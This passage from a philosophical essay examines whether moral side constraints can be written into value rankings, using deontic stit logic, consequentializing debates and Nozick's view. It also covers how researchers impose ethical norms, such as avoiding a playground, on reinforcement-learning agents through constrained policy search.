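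In the last case, dominance creates a duty not to wait, but expected value does not. Waiting cannot turn out better than taking 5 now and may turn out worse, so dominance rules it out. But Q is calculated on the assumption that the agent will later choose 5 over 4, so both options have a Q of 5.

When there are no later choices, the expected ought usually includes all the duties that dominance creates, as well as others. Suppose that every history has some chance of occurring, and that the other agents are equally likely to act in any given way whatever the agent chooses. Then a strongly dominated choice has a lower expected value than the choice that dominates it. So the choices with the highest expected value are all undominated, and they guarantee anything that every undominated choice guarantees. The variant of the doctor example violates the second assumption, because the probability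 of fasting depends on the agent's act.

To derive the additional duties, someone has to supply a probability for every uncertain step and say how much better one history is than another. If nobody can estimate the chance that Walt will attack, Ann can still use dominance, but she cannot calculate Q for refusing. The additional duties also don't consistently bring the logic closer to a side constraint, since Ann has a duty to spare Ben only when Walt is unlikely to attack.

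### Why the logic was built for learning agents

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas designed their logic for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent's designers set the rewards, but they may not be able to tell from them what the trained agent will do. For example, a self-driving car might put other road users at risk to reduce the risk to its passengers, without its designers having noticed that the rewards permit this. The logic is meant to turn what the agent's optimal behaviour guarantees into readable statements of obligation.

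Researchers usually model such agents with a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and a reward for entering each state. In the corresponding stit tree, the initial state is the first moment, and each moment is followed by a new moment for every state that may come next. Returning to an earlier state also creates a new moment, because a moment represents a state at a particular time. Each complete run of the process becomes a history, and the transition probabilities become probabilities of steps between moments.

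The value of a history is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards counting for less. If R(m′) is the reward for reaching m′ and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, the formula becomes

Q(K) = the sum, over every next moment m′ that K may lead to, of Pr(m′ | m) × (R(m′) + γ × the highest Q(K′) at m′)

This is the Bellman equation, which reinforcement-learning researchers use to define the best action. The best action in the decision process is therefore also the best choice in the stit tree. Makarova and Abbas report the same match between optimal policies and optimal strategies.

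A computer can use this match to check whether an agent has a particular obligation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's procedure first finds all the optimal actions. For each one, it removes the alternatives at the first moment and tests whether the required condition holds in what remains. If the condition holds for every optimal action, the agent has the obligation.

Listing all of an agent's obligations is less useful, because even short formulas can yield more than 100,000 of them and most are trivial. In a small grid world, one randomly generated obligation concerned a square that the agent could never enter, and it was satisfied whatever the agent did. A tool built to address this problem learns which obligations a designer finds interesting. In a pilot study, four graduate students gave its suggestions an average score of 66 out of 100, compared with about 13 for random ones.

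An obligation in this sense is whatever the rewards make optimal, even if the designer never intended it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas imagine someone who checks that a nurse robot ought to help a patient, and is then surprised that it sometimes also ought to speed away to the next patient.

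## The view that constraints can be written into the values

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas start from an agent's rewards and work out which duties follow. Some moral philosophers work in the other direction, starting from duties that do not seem to aim at the best result, such as Ann's duty not to kill Ben, and looking for values that would produce them. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, named this project consequentializing and described its basic move, which is to build whatever features of an act a theory treats as relevant into the act's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence.

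Ann's case shows that this move is not enough by itself, because if all killings are equally bad, two are worse than one. Consequentializers think a better choice of values can deal with the problem.

### Why it seems worth doing

Philippa Foot rejected utilitarianism but thought that even its critics are troubled by one idea behind it, that preferring the worse of two outcomes is always a mistake. Dreier found this too strong. A parent can fittingly prefer her own children's safety to that of someone else's children, and the other parent can fittingly prefer the reverse. Portmore's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, allows for such cases by holding that it is never wrong to bring about the outcome one ought to prefer.

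This position draws on the view that people who act intentionally always have some end, even if it is only to do the act itself, as when someone runs for the sake of running. It is then natural to think that reasons for acting come from reasons for wanting those ends. It would be odd if morality forbade someone to do what best achieves the ends she ought to have. Some philosophers, including Paul Hurley, deny that the idea is compelling.

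In Ann's case, the idea favours refusing if she ought to prefer the outcome in which Walt kills two people to the one in which she kills Ben. Consequentializers usually defend this preference by saying that agents have a special responsibility for their own acts, so Ann should blame herself more for killing Ben than for failing to stop Walt. A bystander has no such responsibility for Ann's acts, and may rightly hope that only one person dies.

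### A ranking for each agent

Ann and the bystander can both be right only if outcomes rank differently for different agents. Amartya Sen proposed this in 1982 under the name "evaluator relativity". Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, explains the proposal using a function that each agent should maximise. A neutral theory gives everyone the same function. A relative theory might give Jones and Smith different functions, each counting that man's own children for more than the other's.

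Regan did not think that this treats like cases differently, because Jones and Smith both follow the rule "help your own child". But he noticed that Sen's formalism also allows arbitrary differences, such as a theory on which Jones should value wilderness and Smith should value energy-intensive activities, even though nothing about either man explains the difference.

In *Going Algorithmic*, Baumann uses an example about promises to show that extra weight on a single scale would not have the same effect. Suppose Abe can enable Bert to keep two promises by breaking one of his own. Abe will keep his promise if it has more value than Bert's two combined. Now suppose Bert can enable Abe to keep that promise by breaking his own two. On the same scale, Bert ought to break them. For both men to keep their own promises, the scale would have to rank Abe's promise both above and below Bert's two. Using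 a separate scale for each man removes the contradiction. The outcome in which Abe keeps his promise is better relative to Abe, but not necessarily better for him, since keeping it may make him miserable.

Sen compared value of this kind with beauty. Mount Everest may be beautiful from five miles to the south and not from five miles to the east, and both judgments can be objective. Regan accepted the point about Everest but not the comparison. The two observers can both be right because different patterns of light reach them. If Jones's son breaks his leg, Jones and Smith are judging the same broken leg, and nothing comparable explains how it could be worse from Jones's position. The closest Regan could get to making sense of the idea was that Jones ought to care more about the leg than Smith does, but he thought this was a different idea and did not pursue it.

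Among later consequentializers, Michael Smith held that what is best relative to a person is what that person has most reason to desire, and Portmore ranked outcomes by what the agent ought to prefer. These accounts answer Regan's complaint that relative goodness is mysterious, because most people already have views about what a parent, for example, ought to prefer. They also mean that outcomes are no longer ranked by how good they are from an impartial point of view.

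### Three motives

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts consequentializers by their motives. Earnest consequentializers want a theory they can believe. They find the link between acting and preferring attractive and hope to keep it without utilitarianism's verdicts, which they dislike. The encyclopedia puts Sen and Portmore in this group, though Regan notes that Sen's 1982 essay did not recommend a relative theory.

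Notational consequentializers, such as Dreier in his later work, want to show that the distinction between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories is empty. Schroeder sets out Dreier's argument in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*. John Rawls held that producing equality helps to make an act right, but that equality does not make the outcome good. Someone else might say that producing equality helps to make an act right because equality is a good feature of outcomes. Dreier thinks that these two people would soon discover that they disagree only about notation. He adds that people's idea of a good outcome is not definite enough to be separate from their idea of what to choose. If so, any theory about what to choose is already a theory about which outcomes are best.

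Jennie Louise similarly concluded that everyone is now under the "consequentialist umbrella", so the remaining question is whether value is agent-neutral or agent-relative. The encyclopedia counts her as a notational consequentializer, but Schroeder is unsure which argument she intended.

Pragmatic consequentializers want only a convenient way to represent a moral theory. They include Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele, as well as Lazar, who wanted to apply decision theory to a moral theory that he still explained in other terms.

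The first two motives conflict. Earnest consequentializers think that rewriting a theory makes it more attractive, whereas Dreier thinks that rewriting it changes nothing of substance. Schroeder complains that philosophers have often treated the whole group as a single movement.

### The recipe, and a proof for one moment

The most general method, which Portmore calls the Footian Procedure, ranks the outcome of every act that the original theory permits above the outcome of every available act that it forbids. Act-consequentialism combined with this ranking then permits the same acts as the original theory.

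A short proof in stit models shows that constraints can be written into the values for one agent at one moment. Let T be a moral theory, and let m be a moment at which T permits at least one of Ann's choices. Give each history through m the value 1 if it belongs to a choice that T permits, and 0 if it belongs to one that T forbids. Since Ann's choices partition these histories, each history gets exactly one value.

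Take the dominance ought first.

- Suppose T permits K. Every history in K has the value 1, and no history has a higher value. K therefore weakly dominates every other choice, so no choice strongly dominates K, and K is optimal.
- Suppose T forbids K, and let K′ be a choice that T permits. In every state, K′ leaves open only histories worth 1 and K leaves open only histories worth 0. The independence condition ensures that both leave open at least one history in each state. K′ therefore strongly dominates K, and K is not optimal.

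The proof for expected value is shorter. If T permits K, then Q(K) is the sum of the probabilities of K's histories, each multiplied by 1, so Q(K) = 1. If T forbids K, then Q(K) = 0. Under both definitions, the optimal choices are exactly those that T permits, so Ann ought to see to it that A just when every permitted choice guarantees A.

This gives Ann an unconditional duty to spare Ben if T forbids killing him and refusing is her only other choice. Under the earlier values, the duty disappeared when Walt's chance of attacking rose from 0.4 to 0.6. It now remains, because that chance does not affect the value of any history.

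The recipe, like Nozick's two-valued function, fails if T forbids everything, and Brown argues that no other ranking would do better. The proof also assumes that T gives one verdict on each choice. Suppose T holds that the would-be assassin Lee acts wrongly if he hits the president but not if he fires and misses. Lee's choice to fire contains histories of both kinds. If only those in which he hits are worth 0, not firing has the higher expected value as long as he has some chance of hitting. Lee then has a duty not to fire, which is stronger than T's duty not to hit the president.

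### More than one moment

The values in the proof depend only on what Ann does at m. Once she has chosen, all the remaining histories have the same value, so under these values she may do anything at any later moment. She needs either new values at each moment or one function that covers every moment.

One such function assigns −1 for each forbidden choice that Ann makes in a history. This works for the expected ought if she always has a permitted choice and will make only finitely many choices. Q is calculated on the assumption that she will choose as well as possible later, which means making no further forbidden choices. A forbidden choice now therefore adds exactly one violation, so every permitted choice has a Q exactly 1 higher than every forbidden choice.

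The same function does not work for dominance. Suppose Ann can walk home past a shop, where she will have a chance to steal, or along the river, where she will not. T permits both routes. The river route leaves open only histories worth 0, while the shop route also leaves open one worth −1. The river route therefore dominates, so Ann has a duty to avoid the shop, although T contains no such duty.

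Assigning new values at each moment avoids this problem. Consequentializers have a separate reason to make value relative to times as well as agents. As Baumann mentions, deontological theories typically do not let an agent break a promise now so that she will break fewer in future.

### How much Ann's own killing must weigh

The recipe assigns values without reference to deaths. A more informative ranking would count deaths and give extra weight to a killing that Ann herself commits. Suppose that in Ann's ranking each killing by someone else has a value of −1 and a killing that she commits now has a value of −w. Killing Ben then has a value of −w and refusing has a value of −2, so she has a duty to refuse only if w exceeds 2. If killing Ben would prevent n killings, w must exceed n.

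| Weight w | 2 killings prevented | 3 killings prevented | 1,001 killings prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kill Ben | Kill Ben | Kill Ben |
| 2 | No duty | Kill Ben | Kill Ben |
| 3 | Refuse | No duty | Kill Ben |
| 1,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Kill Ben |

If w is finite, Ann would have a duty to kill Ben if doing so prevented enough other killings. Raising w only increases the number required. An absolute prohibition would need an infinite w, which creates problems when outcomes are uncertain.

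The extra weight has to apply only to the killing that Ann would commit now, not to all her killings. If every death she causes has weight w, then in the case of the bomb she planted yesterday, refusing to kill Ben is worth −2w and killing him is worth −w, so she ought to kill him however large w is. If the deaths from the bomb count as −1 each, refusing is worth −2 and killing Ben is still worth −w, so she again ought to refuse whenever w exceeds 2.

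Threshold deontologists will welcome a constraint that can be outweighed, because they think that killing an innocent person is wrong even to save several others, but not if enough lives are at stake. A finite w represents their view well. In *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, Portmore describes an approach of this kind, on which morality requires agents to adopt the end of not performing certain acts and to give it priority over minimising such acts overall. On this approach, other ends can in principle still affect whether an act is permissible. He contrasts this with a side constraint, which excludes such weighing.

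The large difference in value may be hard to believe. If w is 1,000, Ann must regard her killing Ben as 1,000 times worse than an otherwise similar killing by Walt. Schroeder quotes Christopher Woodard's objection that such a theory assigns very different values to acts that are otherwise morally very similar. The objection is strongest against earnest consequentializers, who have to believe that the values describe what matters. Someone who uses the values only for calculation can accept numbers that would be absurd as such a description.

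Assigning 1 to refusing and 0 to killing Ben in each case, whether two lives are at stake or a million, represents an absolute prohibition. This requires no infinite numbers because the values are set separately for each case rather than by adding up fixed weights for killings. But these values don't show how the cases are related.

### What Oddie and Milne proved

Theories often make finer distinctions than the one between permitted and forbidden acts. Oddie and Milne (1991), in *Act and value*, proved a more general result about representing moral theories by expected value, which Peterson (2008), in *The Asymmetry Argument*, describes in detail. They start with a theory that sorts all the available acts into a finite number of moral categories and so puts the acts in order. On their definition, a theory is consequentialist if it meets three conditions:

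1. It assigns values to states of affairs.
2. The moral status of an act depends only on the value of the act.
3. The value of an act depends on the values and probabilities of its possible consequences.

Oddie and Milne add structural conditions that ensure an act's value is its expected value, calculated with objective probabilities. They prove that every moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart that ranks acts in the same order, provided that the axioms of expected utility hold for all consequences.

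Such a counterpart could exist if outcomes include the acts themselves. We can number the categories from worst to best and assign each possible outcome of an act a value equal to the number of the act's category. All the act's outcomes then have the same value, so its expected value is that number, whatever the probabilities.

Values can rank acts in the same order as a moral theory but still imply different duties. In Peterson's example, Brutus may not murder Caesar (value 0), may imprison him (value 1), and would go beyond his duty by kindly asking him to resign (value 2). Only asking has the highest expected value, so the expected ought requires Brutus to ask, although the original theory also permits imprisonment. Giving both permitted acts a value of 1 removes the unwanted duty, but also the information that asking is better. Peterson's solution is to require only consequences that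 are good enough, so that producing the best ones goes beyond duty.

He mainly criticises the theorem for assuming that a real number can represent the value of every consequence. Any two real numbers can be compared, but someone who must violate either her brother's rights or her sister's may think that neither violation is worse and that they are not equally bad. Real numbers also differ by finite amounts, while a follower of Nozick may think that violating a right is infinitely worse than respecting it. Non-consequentialists can therefore reject the theorem's premises without making a mathematical mistake.

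Peterson still thinks that every moral theory, including these, has a consequentialist counterpart, because different theories can use different systems of measurement. Mathematicians have developed various systems, including one by Melvin Hausner in 1954 that represents values by vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. This requires a broader notion of maximising than the one in Expected Act Utilitarianism, where every value is a finite real number.

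### What the recipe cannot tell anyone

The stit proof relies on Nozick's function and has the same weakness. Ann must know T's verdicts before she can assign the values, so she cannot use the values to predict anything new.

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, give a general reason why such representations are so easy to construct. If the description of each option includes the whole context of choice, no option can occur in more than one context. A ranking can then fit any set of verdicts, as long as every context contains a permitted option, because no verdict in one context restricts the verdicts in another. Histories have the same effect, since refusing to kill Ben when two lives are at stake and refusing when three are at stake are different sets of histories, and the recipe can give them unrelated values. The weight w is more restrictive, because setting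 it at 3 determines what Ann ought to do for every n.

That restriction lets a pragmatic consequentializer infer new verdicts from known ones. Suppose a theory forbids Ann to kill one person to save up to 99 others, but requires it if she can save 100 or more. On the simple scale above, the second verdict means that w is less than 100. Now suppose Ann can do something that is certain to save two people but has a 1 per cent chance of killing Ben. The expected value of this act is higher than −0.01 × 100 = −1, while doing nothing is worth −2. So Ann ought to take the risk, although the original verdicts covered only cases where the killing was certain. This conclusion also assumes that expected value is the right way to extend the theory to risk.

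The ease of the recipe also weakens one argument for consequentialism. Peterson suggests that consequentialists can account for duties, rights and virtues, whereas rival theories cannot account for the fundamental importance of consequences. But someone could rewrite utilitarianism as a Kantian theory by saying that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises happiness. Benjamin Sachs suggests the even simpler method of listing every verdict of a consequentialist theory as a commandment. Baumann observes that such a list hardly looks like a moral theory, and that Kantians and others would have to add their own account of what makes the acts right. Still, if consequentialists may choose any ranking that fits, their rivals can reasonably ask for the same freedom.

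### Adjusting rankings and verdicts together

Portmore proposes an alternative, the Coherentist Procedure, to avoid such arbitrary values. A person using it holds fixed the principle that one act is morally better than another if and only if its outcome ranks higher. They then treat their judgments about acts and their judgments about outcomes as two sources of evidence, and revise each in light of the other until they fit together and with the person's other beliefs.

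Constraints can be written into the values only if people can judge outcomes without first judging acts. Portmore ranks outcomes by what an agent ought to prefer, and people do seem to have views about that which don't depend on their judgments about acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Sergio, who can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people. A parent whose child is in the smaller group may think both that Sergio ought to save the larger group and that she ought to prefer that he save her child.

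The two kinds of judgment can also clash. Someone might think that turning his daughter in to the police would be morally better than protecting her, but also that he ought to prefer the outcome in which he protects her. The recipe would resolve the clash by changing the ranking. The Coherentist Procedure lets him change either judgment, so his final theory may differ from the one he started with. Earnest consequentializers can accept this because they want a more plausible theory, even if it doesn't match the original exactly.

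Under this procedure, Ann cannot set w at 1,000 merely because that protects Ben in the cases she has considered. She has to ask how much more she should care about killing someone herself than about killings by others. Her special responsibility for her own acts supports some difference, but it is much less clear that this responsibility supports a difference large enough to outweigh any number of deaths. If she decides that it does not, she must accept that killing Ben would be right when enough lives are at stake.

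A committed non-consequentialist may remain convinced both that Ann ought to prefer the outcome with fewer killings and that she must not kill Ben. Portmore's procedure requires that person to give up one of these beliefs, because it never revises the principle that connects them. Schroeder thinks that someone who finds both beliefs more plausible than the principle can reject the principle instead, since its support is also largely intuitive.

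## The view that constraints limit the pursuit of value

Someone can believe that two killings are worse than one, that Ann ought to prefer the outcome with fewer killings, and that she still must not kill Ben. Nozick's view is consistent with all three beliefs because it does not derive constraints from any ranking of outcomes, Ann's or anyone else's.

### Separate lives

Nozick's best-known argument for this view, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, begins with choices within a single life. It makes sense to put up with pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers and benefits. Utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, so one person may have to suffer a loss for a larger gain to others. Nozick replied that a society consists only of individual people with their own lives, and no larger being loses a little when Ben dies and gains more when Walt's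 victims survive. If Ann kills Ben to save two others, their survival does not compensate him for his death.

Nozick combined this with Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means, which he took to rule out sacrificing someone for other people's purposes without that person's consent. He therefore rejected both ordinary utilitarianism and a utilitarianism of rights. Both add up gains and losses across people, so either could permit Ann to sacrifice Ben for the sake of others, whether she is adding up pleasures or rights violations.

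The separateness of persons does not establish the prohibition by itself. Walt's victims are separate people too, and if Ann refuses, nothing compensates them for their deaths. If losses to different people cannot be added up, Ann loses the usual reason for killing Ben, but she could still choose either way. The prohibition comes from the Kantian principle, because killing Ben would use his death as a means of saving the others, whereas refusing uses nobody. A consequentialist can agree that using people is bad and ask why Ann shouldn't minimise the number of people used. Nozick has to answer that the principle governs how each agent treats others and does not set a goal to promote, which is close to what he wanted to prove. He also left open whether the need to prevent a moral catastrophe overrides constraints.

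### Different aims and forbidden means

Consequentializers try to get the same verdict by giving Ann her own ranking, in which killing Ben comes below letting Walt kill two people. In *Consequentialism, Agent-Relativity, and Moral Side-Constraints*, Eric Mack argues that having one's own ranking differs from being under a constraint. Agent-relativity concerns who has a reason to promote a given good, whereas a side constraint limits the means people may use, whatever they are promoting.

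Suppose Jones becomes convinced that Smith's happiness gives only Smith a reason to act. Jones might conclude that he may pursue his own happiness by any means that work. His values would then be entirely agent-relative, and he would accept no constraints.

Mack's main target is Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986), which he reads as explaining constraints by the fact that certain acts are especially bad for the agent who does them. In his example, Brown can stop White from killing two bystanders only by killing a third. If killing the third is worse for Brown than White's two killings are, Brown has a reason to hold back. Mack thinks this may explain Brown's squeamishness, but because it appeals only to what is bad for Brown, it does not explain why Brown would wrong the bystander or how the bystander comes to have a right against him.

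That criticism is less effective against later consequentializers. Portmore ranks outcomes by what an agent ought to prefer, and people ought to prefer many things that do them no good, so Brown's ranking need not be about his own welfare. But it still describes only what Brown should prefer, so the bystander's right needs another source.

Mack sees an indirect link between agent-relative value and constraints. If there is no good that everyone has reason to promote, a moral rule that binds everyone cannot direct them to a common end, so it can only forbid certain means of pursuing their separate ends. This argument describes only what shared moral rules would have to be like if there are any, so Jones could accept it and deny that any exist.

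### First the permitted choices, then the best of them

To state the side-constraint view, let C be the set of available choices that break a constraint, and let Q(K) be the expected value of choice K.

1. Remove every choice in C. Call the remaining set P.
2. Find the choices in P with the highest Q.
3. The agent ought to see to it that A if all of those choices guarantee A.

The expected ought does not include the first step and is based on a comparison of all the available choices. Suppose Walt is certain to attack, each killing has a value of −10, and Ann has the third option of shouting a warning, which gives one of Walt's two victims a 0.5 chance of escaping.

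| Choice | Expected value | Breaks the constraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Kill Ben | −10 | Yes |
| Shout | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × (−20) = −15 | No |
| Do nothing | −20 | No |

Killing Ben has the highest expected value, but the first step rules out that choice. Shouting is the better of the two remaining choices, so Ann ought to shout. She also ought to see to it that she does not kill Ben. Every choice in P guarantees that she doesn't, so this duty would hold however the values changed. Her duty to shout, however, depends on the values. If a warning were likely to provoke Walt into killing a third person, she ought to keep quiet.

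The order of the steps matters because if Ann first looked for the best choice and then checked whether it was permitted, she would learn only that she must not kill Ben, and not whether to shout.

A consequentializer can match these verdicts with a ranking that places every permitted choice above every forbidden one and then orders each group by Q. The two-step structure has the advantage that it doesn't change the values. Ann can agree with a bystander that her killing Ben would be exactly as bad as a killing by Walt, so she avoids the objection that she must regard one killing as 1,000 times worse than a very similar one.

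### Logics that mark choices

Some logicians have built stit logics in which nobody has to assign values at all. Kees van Berkel and Tim Lyon did so in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*, on the grounds that moral problems usually resist quantification and that every available utility function comes with puzzles of its own. In their models, certain histories at each moment are marked as ideal for each agent. An agent ought to see to it that A if A is true in all the histories that are ideal for that agent. The marks must meet four conditions:

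1. The ideal histories all pass through the present moment.
2. At least one of the agent's choices contains only ideal histories.
3. The same histories are ideal whichever history turns out to be the actual one.
4. No choice contains both ideal and non-ideal histories.

Together, these conditions amount to marking whole choices as ideal. If Ann's only ideal choices are those in which she spares Ben, she has a duty to spare him however likely Walt is to attack. Each agent has their own set of ideal choices, and the independence of agents guarantees that everyone can make an ideal choice at the same time.

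Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, use a similar method. They label some of each agent's possible actions as allowed, always including at least one, and the agent ought to perform one of the allowed actions. The labels can change over time, so the logic can express duties that begin or end with an event, such as a borrower's duty to pay interest every year until she repays the loan. What an agent ought to do now does not depend on what others are choosing at the same moment, but someone's choice now can change what people ought to do next. If a seller accepts an offer for a phone, the seller then has a duty to hand it over and the buyer a duty to pay.

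### What logicians gain by dropping values

The four conditions are separate assumptions, so a logician can drop some of them. Van Berkel and Lyon (2021) do this in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* to study the principle that ought implies can. They find ten versions of it in the philosophical literature. Horty's definition includes one of them, that a duty requires the ability to fulfil it. Four of the ten are listed below, where "A" stands for what ought to be so.

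| Ought implies | Requirement | Example of what it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | The agent has no duty that A be false | Duties both to open a window and to leave it shut |
| Actual possibility | A can come true from the present moment | A duty to open a window that nobody can now open |
| Ability | One of the agent's choices guarantees A | A duty to bring about an eclipse of the moon |
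| Control | One choice guarantees A and another guarantees that A is false | A duty to turn on a light that someone else may turn on anyway |

Van Berkel and Lyon order sixteen combinations of conditions by strength, showing which versions of the principle entail others. For instance, anyone who accepts the ability version must also accept the two possibility versions. The strongest combination yields Horty's dominance ought.

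The weaker logics allow duties that the dominance ought excludes. Suppose Ann has promised to meet two friends at noon in different towns. If her ideal histories need not pass through the present moment, they can be histories in which she keeps both promises, even though she can no longer reach any of those histories. Each promise then gives her a duty, and because agglomeration still holds, she ought to keep both. She cannot do so, so "ought" does not imply "can" in these logics.

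A weaker logic can also give Lee, the would-be assassin, a weaker duty simply not to kill the president, which the dominance ought cannot express. Suppose a logician drops the fourth condition and marks as ideal every history in which Lee does not kill the president, including those in which he fires and misses. It then ought to be the case for Lee that he does not kill the president. It does not follow that he ought to guarantee this, because he fails to guarantee it in some of the ideal histories. The weaker duty gives Lee less guidance, however, because when he is deciding whether to fire, he cannot know whether firing will break it.

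### What the marks leave unexplained

*A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* shows that, with all four conditions in place, the marks support the same inferences about duty as values do, but they do not give the same explanation. In Horty's logic, a duty can be explained by the better histories that an agent's choices leave open. A mark only records that a choice is ideal. A logician could just as easily mark killing Ben as ideal and sparing him as not ideal, and the logic would permit it.

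The marks also cover only the first step of the side-constraint view. If shouting and doing nothing are both marked as permitted, Ann still needs some measure of value to work out that she ought to shout.

Values can be restored to these models. Van Berkel (2023), in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, shows that two different values are enough if a history's value can change from one moment to the next, but not if each history keeps one value throughout. In his example, two friends have certain duties after complying with an earlier duty and different duties after violating it. A case with one agent shows the problem more simply.

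Suppose Ann ought to visit her aunt. If she goes, she ought to thank her afterwards, and if she stays away, she ought to apologise. All these duties can be derived from four values by maximising expected value.

| | Does what she then ought to do | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 4 | 3 |
| Stays away | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the only values are 1 and 0. For Ann to have a duty to apologise after staying away, apologising must be worth 1 and not apologising 0. For her to have a duty to visit, every history in which she visits must be at least as good as every history in which she stays away. Since staying away and apologising is worth 1, every history in which she visits must also be worth 1. But then thanking her aunt is no better than not thanking her, so Ann has no duty to thank her.

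Nozick's function, which assigns 1 to what a theory permits and 0 to what it forbids, therefore cannot represent even these three duties if each history has a single fixed value. Van Berkel conjectures, but does not prove, that one can always assign suitable values to whole histories if those values can be any natural numbers.

### The drone and the playground

Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas devised the logic of Expected Act Utilitarianism and later had to decide how to handle a norm that an agent's rewards do not support. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), they describe a drone that carries hazardous biological material across a city to a hospital. The city is a small grid, and the drone can try to move in four directions. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7, and otherwise the wind pushes the drone in another direction. The drone earns 10 points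 for being at the hospital and loses 1 for being anywhere else, so it maximises its reward by taking the shortest route.

That route goes over a children's playground, where an accident would be especially harmful. The designers gave the drone a separate obligation to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75, rather than adding a penalty for entering it, because balancing rewards may become more arbitrary as the number of moral conflicts grows. They chose this threshold only for the experiment, and they say that in practice it should come from an analysis of how much risk the people affected will accept. Even in the best case, the safer path is almost twice as long.

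Their program starts with the policy that earns the most reward and adjusts it step by step. It can calculate which small changes would most increase the expected reward and which would most increase the chance of avoiding the playground. One method follows the average of these two directions. Another follows the direction that most increases the chance of avoiding the playground while that chance is below 0.75, then follows the direction that most increases the expected reward once it is above.

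| Policy | Chance of avoiding the playground | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward | Near 0 | 142 |
| Average of the two directions | Near 1 | Just under 110 |
| Alternating directions | About 0.75 | Almost 120 |

With the alternating method, meeting the obligation lowered the drone's expected utility by about 22 points, or 15 per cent. The true loss may be smaller, since the method does not guarantee finding the best policy that meets the obligation.

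A second experiment used 24 randomly generated grids in which the agent had to avoid valuable coins, again with a compliance threshold of 0.75. During training, a "shield" blocked any action that would violate the obligation. When the program adjusted the policy only to increase reward, the agent never learned to avoid the coins on its own, and its average chance of complying without the shield would have been below 0.2. The alternating method raised that chance towards the threshold, so the agent could later do without the shield.

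### A duty the drone does not have

By the logic's definition, an agent's strategic duties cover only what its optimal policies guarantee. The drone's optimal policy almost certainly takes it over the playground, so the drone has no duty to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75. It even has a duty to keep the probability of avoiding the playground below 0.75, because its optimal policy guarantees that.

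The designers wrote the obligation in the notation of the logic, but they added it themselves rather than deriving it from the drone's rewards. They then moved the drone away from the policy that its rewards make optimal. The obligation has the structure of a side constraint, because it limits which policies are acceptable and the reward is used to choose among the acceptable ones. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also call ethical obligations non-negotiable, a description that would not fit well with duties that change whenever the rewards do.

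### Searching among permitted policies

Makarova and Abbas make the separation explicit. They distinguish an agent's mission, which the reward represents, from the norms that limit how it may carry out the mission. A care robot might have the mission of getting through the morning's tasks quickly, while social norms require that breakfast usually come after the shower and that medicine come after breakfast except on fasting days. The problem is then to

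maximise V(π) over all policies π that satisfy the norm,

where V(π) is the expected discounted reward from following π. Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the norm and goes through the states one at a time. At each state it does the following:

1. For each available action, it calculates the chance of satisfying the norm if the rest of the policy stays the same.
2. It discards actions for which that chance is below the required threshold.
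3. It finds the remaining action with the highest expected value, and switches to it if this improves the policy.

The algorithm stops when a full round produces no changes. Makarova and Abbas prove that the final policy satisfies the norm and that no change at a single state could improve it without violating the norm. A better permitted policy may still exist if reaching it requires changes at several states at once.

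In a test with four states, the norm was to reach a particular state with a probability of at least 0.4. The algorithm raised the policy's value from 69.98 to 71.05, the highest that any permitted policy could achieve. But in a test with a robot moving around a grid of six states, it stopped at 26.03, although the best permitted policy was worth 78.71. Having the algorithm sometimes choose a permitted action at random helped it avoid stopping too early. When the norm was to reach a goal without first entering a hazard, with a probability of at least 0.85, the algorithm found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs at its most successful setting.

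Ann could easily choose the best permitted option because she had only three choices. The choice is harder for an agent with a policy, because whether an action is permitted in one state can depend on what the agent will do in other states.

### A second, hidden value

Makarova and Abbas reply to the charge that the norm is not derived from values. In their logic, having an obligation means that the best policies fulfil it. So if an agent has the obligation, there must be some reward function under which fulfilling it is optimal. They call the mission's reward explicit and this other reward implicit. The agent can then be described as maximising two values in order. Among the policies that maximise the implicit reward, it chooses one that maximises the explicit reward. The algorithm never uses the implicit reward, and its designers do not know what that reward is.

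Makarova and Abbas cite work by Skalse and Abate and by Yang, Littman and Carbin as showing that some common goals cannot be captured by a single numerical reward assigned at each step. In particular, for some requirements stated in linear temporal logic, which describes how events follow one another, no such reward guarantees that a policy maximising it will meet the requirement. Makarova and Abbas state their norms in a different logic, and they suspect but have not shown that the same limit applies there.

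Norms about the order of events illustrate the difficulty. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider letting the drone fly over the playground if it visits a checkpoint, where its cargo is inspected. A reward attached to the playground is the same whether or not the drone has visited the checkpoint. The policy also depends only on the drone's present position, so it cannot make the short route conditional on an earlier inspection. As a result, the checkpoint policy had an expected utility below 40. Designers could fix this case by recording the visit in the state, but other norms might require unlimited memory.

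These results do not apply to values on whole histories, because such values need not be sums of rewards for single steps. A stit model can assign any number to any history, so it can give 1 to every history in which the drone visits the checkpoint before crossing the playground or never crosses it, and 0 to all the others. No single-step reward then has to carry information about the past.

But someone then has to decide which histories get the value 1, and the obvious way is to check which of them satisfy the norm. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that this is circular. They want to explain the obligation by what happens in the best histories, meaning those with the highest value. But to assign the values, they need a criterion for which histories are best, and stating it requires a logical formula of the kind they started with. They concede that this seems to make the second value unnecessary,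 contrary to the basic idea in stit logic that obligations come from utilities. Nozick's two-valued function has the same defect.

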